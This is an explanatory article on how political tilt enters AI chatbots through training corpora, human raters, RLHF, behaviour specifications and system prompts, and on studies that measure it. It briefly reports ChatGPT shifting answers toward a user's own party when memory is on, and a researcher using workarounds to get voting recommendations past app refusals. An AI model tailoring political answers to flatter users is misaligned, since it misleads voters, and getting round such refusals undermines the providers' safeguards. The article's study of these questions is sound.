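# Political influence on AI models through human feedback and company rules, and the accountability gap it creates

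## Where a chatbot's political answers come from

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce new text. People use them for politics as well as for recipes and homework. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to help them decide how to vote.

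What a chatbot tells those voters depends partly on decisions by its provider, the company that trains the model and offers it to users. Providers pay raters to compare, score or write answers for training, and they draft rules for how the model should behave. Either the raters' work or the rules can give a model a political tilt, meaning a systematic difference in how it treats opposing positions. No electorate or public body authorised those decisions. Some critics therefore see an accountability gap, in which someone exercises power over others who cannot see it, demand reasons for it or get it changed. Others see a private company using the same editorial freedom as a newspaper. They disagree about how political influence enters a model, who authorised it, and what could expose or correct it.

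Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The chatbot could recommend a rise, recommend against one, lay out the evidence on jobs and pay, or decline to take a side. Even an answer that looks balanced involves choices, such as which studies come first and whether possible job losses get one sentence or three. Several groups influence those choices, most of them long before the user asks.

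### The corpus

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection called the corpus. A corpus taken from the web will contain newspaper columns on both sides of the minimum wage debate, as well as economics papers, campaign leaflets and forum arguments about it. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the minimum-wage question, it might produce another survey question or the opening of an essay.

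At this stage, the engineers who assemble the corpus choose which sites to collect, which languages to keep, and how to filter out spam, duplicates and bad writing. These are mostly decisions about quality, and probably few of the engineers are thinking about political issues such as the minimum wage when they make them.

The text used to train a chatbot can lean politically. Ceron and colleagues studied three models whose makers disclose their training text (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They drew large random samples from each corpus and used two other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned recognisably left or right. Among those, every corpus had between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The sorting missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning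 ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

The researchers then questioned the models on eight policy areas, including social welfare and migration, and compared the answers with the positions that prevailed in the training text. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and most of the base models already showed it. Eight policy areas provide few data points, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove that a different corpus would have produced different answers. Heavily and lightly filtered corpora leaned the same way, differing mainly in how strongly they leaned on a few issues. If that holds generally, the way engineers filter a corpus affects its political direction less than the earlier decision to train on English-language web text.

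### Raters and their instructions

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers people. It usually starts with people writing questions and ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Someone who writes the ideal answer to a question about the minimum wage decides what a good answer looks like, down to the order of the arguments.

The people who do this work come from a range of professions. Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, also place doctors and engineers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote sample questions,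 ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers referred only to "the client". On a later project she graded chatbots' conversations with real users, partly on whether the tone was appropriate.

Google relies on thousands of contract workers from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company, to rate and moderate the output of Gemini and other products. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian investigation in which one worker described dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. In another extract, reposted as Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, an interviewee complained that guidelines changed too quickly to be enforced consistently. Such workers can hardly plan any political influence they have, because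 they do not know where their judgements go.

Those judgements reach the model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the method into four steps, which are easy to follow using the minimum wage as an example.

1. Raters compare answers. One answer recommends a rise, another sets out the arguments on both sides, and each rater picks the better one.
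2. The provider combines their choices. If two raters out of three prefer the two-sided answer, a majority rule records a win for it, and the third rater's view drops out.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to the combined choices. This is a second model that gives any answer a number predicting how much raters would like it, including answers on rent control or tariffs that no rater ever saw.
4. They train the chatbot against the reward model, adjusting it until it tends to produce answers with high scores.

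Some newer methods skip the last two steps and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly, but they use the same raw material.

The provider decides whom to hire as raters, what the rating instructions say, how to check the work and what to do when raters disagree. Coyne shows that two providers handled this differently in 2022. OpenAI's researchers, describing an early system called InstructGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used a threshold of 75% agreement with their own judgements to screen candidates. Anthropic's researchers mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. On a question about the minimum wage, OpenAI's procedure would tend to reproduce its researchers' view of a good answer, while Anthropic's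 would leave more of that judgement to the raters.

Rating instructions can also be unintentionally ambiguous. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, personal judgement or community standards. An answer recommending a higher minimum wage might pass on one reading and fail on another. Providers can change these instructions quickly. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report that Google had told GlobalLogic to stop letting raters skip questions far outside their expertise. This changed who judged which answers, though the change was not about politics. The public learned of it only because a news site saw internal guidance.

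AI models now do part of the raters' work. A model compares answers using written principles, and its choices serve as training data. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes an early version with two phases. In the first, the model criticised and revised its own answers using a set of principles. In the second, an AI replaced human raters in judging which of two answers was less harmful, so the model received no human data on harmlessness. This moves influence from the raters to the people who write the principles. Their control is incomplete, because the model relies on associations from its own pre-training when it applies a word like "fair" to an answer about wages, as Coyne notes.

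Researchers have not settled how much political difference all this makes compared with the corpus. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They asked each model which side had acted more justifiably in invented clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families had moved in the direction one would expect given the developer's home country or region. In the most extreme case, Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, the odds of favouring China rose from about even to roughly 18 to 1.

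This finding is easier to reconcile with the corpus explanation than it seems. Bladon and Bent tested which countries the models sympathized with, and attitudes to welfare or wages may have a different origin. They also cannot rule out that the base models had preferences their test failed to detect. Ceron and colleagues, who followed one model, OLMo 3, through successive stages, found that its post-training data leaned left even more heavily than its corpus. Post-training therefore reinforced a leaning that OLMo 3 already had, whereas it seems to have introduced one in Qwen.

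### Written rules and system prompts

The behaviour specification, a provider's written statement of how its model should behave, ranks above the rating instructions. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across its departments approves the final wording. The company also collects public comments and has acted on some of them, but outsiders do not take part in approval.

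Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it, with contributions from many others, including several Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith describe it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and write that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A sentence in such a document about how to treat contested questions can matter more than any individual rater's opinion, since it can govern the training data.

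A specification also sets out who may overrule whom. Some rules in the Model Spec are fixed, and nobody using the model can switch them off. Others are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Objectivity is a firmer kind of default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user who asks whether the minimum wage should rise ought to get an even-handed answer, but one who asks for a speech in favour of a rise can have it. Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, have similar freedom within the company's limits. For example, a restaurant owners' association could build a chatbot that argues against a higher minimum wage, and a trade union one that argues for it.

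OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It kept the division of labour between itself, developers and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

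The writers of the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, are the last people to influence a chatbot's answers before the user does. Providers write system prompts for their own apps, and developers write them for theirs. A system prompt changes answers without retraining, so an instruction to "mention the effect on small businesses whenever wages come up" would take effect in the next conversation. Users do not normally see these instructions. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover unintentional lapses or the restaurant owners' chatbot.

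### Intended, side-effect and perceived tilt

Because many people shape a chatbot's answers, a slanted answer on the minimum wage is not enough to show whether anyone intended the slant. People who debate chatbots publicly often overlook this and treat every slanted answer as evidence of a company's politics.

Tilt is intended when the provider chooses it. If a company told raters to mark down any answer opposing a higher minimum wage, the tilt would be intended, and the company's documents would prove it. The large providers mostly say they aim to avoid tilt. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* restates a commitment to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". Somebody must still decide what objectivity means for a given question, and people who disagree about the minimum wage may disagree about that too.

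Political tilt can also arise as a side effect. Raters might prefer answers that sound compassionate, and so reward sympathy for low-paid workers slightly more often than concern for their employers, without any of them thinking about politics. OpenAI admits more generally that it can "inadvertently teach" behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI has built a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics to track political bias in its models, which it would not need if stating the aim were enough to achieve it.

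A political tilt may begin as an unplanned side effect, but once a provider has measured it and released the model anyway, leaving it in place is a decision. That decision may be defensible if correcting the tilt would make the answers less accurate, but someone made it and could give reasons for it.

Perceived tilt is the political slant users believe a model has, which can differ from any slant in its answers. Work reviewed in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that people prefer more neutral responses and see a leftward slant in many models' answers on American politics. But these beliefs are easy to influence. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers wrote a warning for Republicans that models like ChatGPT may lean left because of their training data, and a nearly identical one for Democrats that the same models may lean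 right. As the title indicates, people are less persuaded by a chatbot they believe is biased. Two readers could therefore see opposite slants in the same answer on the minimum wage, so complaints from both sides would not show that a company's model was neutral.

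## How political tilt is measured and what current models show

Calling an answer politically tilted means comparing it with an answer that would have been neutral. Researchers, journalists and providers have chosen different points of comparison, which explains much of their disagreement about current models.

### One answer, four baselines

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models 30 political questions, including whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, quotes an Alibaba model's reply. The model recommended abolition on the grounds that the death penalty gives nobody a second chance and that "human life is always valuable, even when someone has done something terrible", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

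This reply leans left of the midpoint between the two American parties. It gives only the case for abolishing the death penalty, and the Americans who rated it also saw it as left-leaning. But the political midpoint differs between countries. The European Union bans the death penalty in its member states, so a reader in Stockholm or Madrid would probably find the same reply unremarkable.

The model's answer also looks biased when measured against American public opinion. A majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup polling cited in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), so the answer matched the minority view. Some answers that are neutral relative to the party midpoint would also be biased by this baseline. A reply that gave each side equal space would under-represent the majority, and the size of the error would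 change with every poll.

Experts would find no factual error in the reply, though a specialist might complain that it omits evidence on deterrence. It is true that an executed person gets no second chance, and no criminologist can test whether human life is always valuable. Hall regards the death penalty as a topic on which people may agree about the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. Expert consensus is a more useful baseline for questions such as whether a tariff raised prices, where an answer halfway between the parties' positions could be wrong.

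The remaining baseline, equal treatment of mirrored requests, cannot be tested with a single answer, so the quoted reply does not show whether the Alibaba model meets it. A tester asks the model to argue for abolishing the death penalty, separately asks it to argue for keeping it, and compares the results. The model would pass if it wrote both essays with equal care, whatever it recommends when nobody has asked for a side, and fail if it wrote a full essay for abolition but only a grudging paragraph for the death penalty.

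Many scholars doubt that any of this could produce a neutral answer. They argue that a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger. In a state that executes people, for example, an answer that takes no side on the death penalty does nothing to challenge the practice. Hall accepts a version of this argument and says there is "no clean solution". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites Stanford researchers who say that users bring their own leanings into the conversation, on top of those in the training text.

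The same Stanford researchers reply that a company can still approximate neutrality by having the model decline political questions, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label one-sided answers as one-sided. This seems right, though limited. Some answers are less slanted than others even though none is perfectly neutral, and readers did see less slant when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral.

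However, people who accept the advice to present all reasonable viewpoints can still disagree about which viewpoints are reasonable. In a Washington Post test, Google's Gemini gave both sides on whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model in the test offered an argument for conquest. Some readers will think Gemini was the only neutral model, while others will think it made the idea seem more respectable than it is.

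In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed instead that users should be able to personalise the model, since "neutral" means different things to different people. Hall sees the appeal, because no company would then dictate values to everyone, but he asks whether it is good for people to use an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

### What readers and reporters see

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the public's judgment as the baseline for measuring slant. They showed 10,007 Americans anonymised answers side by side and collected 180,126 assessments of their partisan slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Because the answers were anonymised, respondents could not judge a model by its brand.

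On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, whose average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. DeepSeek's models were rated about the same as Google's. Respondents rated answers from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased, as the second most left-leaning. After the project had covered models up to late summer 2025, Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture*, on freesystems, that respondents had rated Grok the most left-wing of all.

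Partisan resentment cannot easily explain why Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the tilt, but their agreement does not show that they were right. Hall concedes that an answer people think is neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct one may seem slanted to them. The questions were mostly about trade-offs between values, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

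The Washington Post put the same questions to newer models in June 2026, with a reporter instead of the ten thousand readers judging the answers. According to Schaul, each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and the reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The newspaper then asked every question five times and had a small AI model classify the replies. That model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the proportions stayed fairly stable.

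OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones just once. The positions it endorsed included higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments nearly as often. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its wholly left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing social media site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones.

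OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit cannot fully explain the one-sidedness, because Gemini presented two sides within it. But a model with a mild preference could well write a balanced page and still use a 30-word answer to present only the side it favors. The Post's figures are therefore a better measure of how often a model takes a side than of how far it leans. The limit may also help explain why DeepSeek's models looked neutral to readers in 2025 but strongly left-leaning to a reporter a year later. The researchers in 2025 had asked for longer answers, though the models had also changed by the second test.

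### The trouble with political quizzes

Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political questionnaires designed for people. The Political Compass Test uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic and a social scale, and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz uses 16 questions to assign a political type. The chatbot Arya was the most conservative of the seven on the Political Compass, and on Pew's quiz it fell into the type furthest to the right, "faith and flag conservative".

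Gab may have changed Arya between the two tests. Another possible explanation is that developers can train a model to pick conservative options without much altering the arguments it produces when it writes freely. Arya's picks were also not very stable, since it gave different answers across three attempts on 42.5% of the questions.

Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings takes this contradiction partly as a sign that the quizzes are crude. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also conclude that single-axis tests are insufficient.

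Researchers also have to get chatbots to answer the quiz. Brookings' researchers told each chatbot to choose one of the listed options and repeated the demand up to five times. Most complied after one or two reminders, but Gemini never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused or described its choice as arbitrary. Few people use chatbots this way, which is one reason OpenAI's researchers rejected multiple-choice questions when they designed their own test.

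The strongest evidence for caution in interpreting political quizzes comes from a Swiss study, *The Invisible Coalition Partner* (Barmettler, 2026). Barmettler gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models had roughly the same position, left of centre. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the government's official summaries of 48 real federal referendums and asked them to vote. In these votes, the models agreed most with two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP, and less with the Social Democrats and Greens.

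Some of that movement to the centre has little to do with politics. Grok and a model from the French company Mistral voted No on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whichever side had proposed them. Mistral's model approved 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. These results are a weak basis for calling such a model left-wing or right-wing.

### Naming a candidate

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked more directly whom OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 would tell people to vote for in the American midterm elections. Its researchers used the developer interface (API) with web search on. Bot Mutiny's *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which told the model to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". GPT picked the Democrat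 in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%.

Those percentages leave out refusals. 蕃新聞's *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?", 2026) analyzed Convovo's published data. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times, for 1,437 responses per model. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. With refusals included in the total, GPT named a Democrat in 75% of responses and Grok named a Republican in 66%. The lean remains very large, and it persisted in districts that heavily favor the other party. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

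GPT tended to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and sometimes left the Republican out of its searches altogether. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and posts from X appeared in 41%. GPT drew heavily on Wikipedia, Reddit and the news organisations Associated Press and Axios.

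Parikh then turned off search in 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused 27 times and picked a Democrat the other three times. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's comes from what it searches for.

The conclusion about GPT looks sound, but the one about Grok is shakier. In a larger run without search, Grok refused all three times it was asked about 441 of the 479 races, and a refusal doesn't indicate a preference in either direction. This run also supplied names and parties, which the original prompt had not, so two things changed at once. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (small units of text) that Convovo's researchers had not written and could not read. These tokens may have contained instructions, but nobody outside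 xAI knows what was in them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, and Convovo did find that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same request. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from both apps, but most voters will not try them.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, examined the answers ChatGPT gives on ordinary users' accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users in five states installed a browser extension that put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges checked the answers for slant without being told which had used memory. The questions included requests for voting advice,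 such as whom to choose in Texas if the cost of living matters most. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in 2 of 576 answers.

Both endorsements came with memory on. One went to a user in Michigan, a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy and had received a balanced answer with memory off. The average effect was much smaller. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, mostly by changing what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT therefore already does something like what Altman proposed as a solution, though only slightly and without being asked. Tests through the API cannot detect this because they start without any history.

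The 97% and the 2 in 576 are compatible because the Princeton audit measured what OpenAI's own app tells people who ask normally, while Convovo measured what the underlying model says when it is forbidden to hedge. A developer could also forbid hedging in a voter guide built on OpenAI's model, and its users would then get answers much closer to Convovo's result.

### When the centre is somewhere else

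Most of these tests measure tilt by the standards of American politics. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology tested six models on Swedish politics instead. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 propositions, most of them from popular Swedish voting guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, letters and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, so each model received 24,717 requests, for a total of 148,302.

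Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), with balanced texts at 0. A model's position on a proposition is the average over its answers to the neutral version, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against:

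$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46$$

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed from them on migration and crime. It supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the others scored close to zero. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, which made up at least half of its answers on 77 of the 107 propositions.

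Bruinsma and colleagues then measured how far each model was from each party. A distance of 0 would mean identical positions on every issue, and 4 would mean the greatest possible disagreement. Here are three of the six models, with the parties ordered from left to right:

| Party | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
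| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the margins were not statistically significant. Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party", Bruinsma said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

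One reason to be careful with this result is that the voting guides record each party as agreeing or disagreeing, mildly or completely, but never as neutral. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be at a distance of 1 or 2 from every party on every issue, and would end up nearest to the party with the mildest positions. This may explain some of the apparent closeness to the Social Democrats.

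The other reason is that the "neutral" requests were not always neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites agreement. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposition. The five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which are positions from opposite camps. This looks more like compliance with the request than centrism. Grok's differences from the other models are better evidence, because all six received the same wording.

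An OpenAI model was the most one-sided in the Post's test, but a closely related version was the most balanced in the Swedish study. The Post asked for a view in 30 words, while the Swedish team asked for speeches and letters that could run to several hundred. The political spectrum also differs between the two countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar study of writing tasks in the United States, and they suggest that Swedish politics is generally further to the left. For example, a text defending public health care can seem Democratic to American readers but uncontroversial to Swedish ones.

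The sources that models draw on also differ between countries. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI fictional voter profiles and asked them to recommend one of eleven parties in a Japanese election. Stanford APARC reports that searching X strengthened left-leaning recommendations, although the American debate would suggest a pull to the right. The researchers also discuss models that retrieve material from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classify it as ordinary news media.

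### The providers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of their own in late 2025. Neither asks where a model stands between left and right.

OpenAI looks for five faults in an answer. The model may dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify it with charged language, present political opinions as its own, cover only one side where several are legitimate, or refuse a political question without a good reason. OpenAI words the questions on each topic in five ways, from liberal and charged to conservative and charged. On immigration, one version includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and another begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

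OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The models showed little bias on neutral questions but more on charged ones, and strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones. Applying the same method to a sample of real traffic, the company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

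The 0.01% figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and homework help, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, it would be 1%. The test also leaves out web search, which seems to have mattered a great deal for Grok in Convovo's experiment, and its detailed results cover only American English.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the mirrored-request baseline. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair setting the same task from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model loses marks if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and offers bullet points for the other. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

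Anthropic also counted how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views from 28% to 35%. The company says it tests for political bias before every model launch.

A model can do well on this test and still lean strongly to one side by default, just as someone can write excellent speeches for both parties and always vote for the same one. The mirrored baseline also rewards equal treatment even when the evidence favors one side. Anthropic lists other limits: the topics are mainly American, each conversation is a single question and answer, and the models ran under different conditions. The Claude models had their usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says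 such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Gemini ranked first without one, so the prompt doesn't fully determine the results, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5 might shrink under equal conditions.

Nothing suggests that either company falsified its results. The problem is that the company chooses the definition of objectivity and then trains its models towards it. OpenAI built its test partly "to test and train" its models, so a better score shows that ChatGPT has moved closer to OpenAI's idea of objectivity, but not whether it has moved closer to anyone else's. A critic who disagrees with the Model Spec's standard of objectivity would learn little from a 30% improvement, because OpenAI wrote the reference answers to illustrate the Model Spec.

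AI graders can also misjudge political slant. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models frequently classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised far-left content in 19.2% of cases but far-right content in only 2.0%. Hall also says that AI cannot yet accurately predict how users will perceive an answer. When Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others, GPT-5 agreed with it on even-handedness in 92% of cases, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%. High agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could still make the same mistakes.

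The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed because they applied different standards of fairness. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* traces their largest gap, over Llama 4, to pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but avoided the task. GPT-5 sometimes rated such pairs as even-handed, while Claude did not. Claude's stricter standard is easy to defend, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about the issue's complexity has not received the same service as a user who gets the argument. But other standards are possible, and Llama 4's score depends on which one the grader uses.

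Brookings criticises both companies' tests as opaque and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can apply. Such a standard matters more now that the US government wants neutrality in the models it buys. The criticism fits OpenAI, which published its definitions and some examples but no way to reproduce the results. It is less fair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions. Anyone who prefers GPT-5's interpretation of fairness, or a third one, can rewrite those instructions and check whether the ranking changes.

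## How raters' choices become a model's political preferences

Tests of a finished model can show that it leans politically, but not why. Raters are one possible cause, and their influence depends on whom the provider recruits and keeps, what it asks them to compare, how it combines their choices, and how strongly it then trains the model to produce answers they prefer.

The fullest public account of this process is more than four years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

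### Recruitment and screening

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those, about three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics. A question about politics might not have helped much, since it's hard to infer a labeller's opinion of the American minimum wage from how she votes in Bangladesh.

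Politics could also enter through the hiring test. Candidates read prompts and answers and flagged the sensitive ones, meaning any that might provoke strong negative feelings. Ouyang and colleagues gave political content as one example. The researchers had flagged the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them, and they did the same with rankings of answers by quality. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used 75% agreement as a soft threshold and made the final selection subjectively.

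Someone who saw politics very differently from OpenAI's staff was therefore less likely to get the job. But if a fifth of the test items were political, a candidate who agreed with the researchers on 85% of the other items and only 40% of the political ones would score 76% and could still pass. This kind of screening is a fairly weak political filter unless much of the test is political.

Providers commonly screen labellers and keep only those who agree closely with experts, a practice described in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne argues that a provider that checks raters against its own answers is using them to apply its designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If a rater disagrees, the designers have no reason to defer to her.

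Some of OpenAI's results suggest that the screening made little difference overall. The company hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without screening them and kept their judgements out of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened labellers did. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77% compared with 73%. But these figures are averages over all the prompts in the sample, and customers mostly wanted the model to write, brainstorm or answer questions, so a political disagreement over one prompt in a hundred would barely change them.

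In a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of its labellers, of the researchers themselves, and of OpenAI's customers, whose prompts supplied most of the questions. The customers were not a cross-section of the public either, since they came off a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI's employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that everybody would endorse.

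Anthropic hired many of its raters from among American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It chose which workers to keep based on how well they wrote. Its researchers later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, while blind guessing between two answers would give 50%. Few of the workers had much influence, because roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data by the time Anthropic selected its regular workers.

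A group that small can lean to one side by chance. A random sample of 20 people from a country divided evenly between two parties will split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time.

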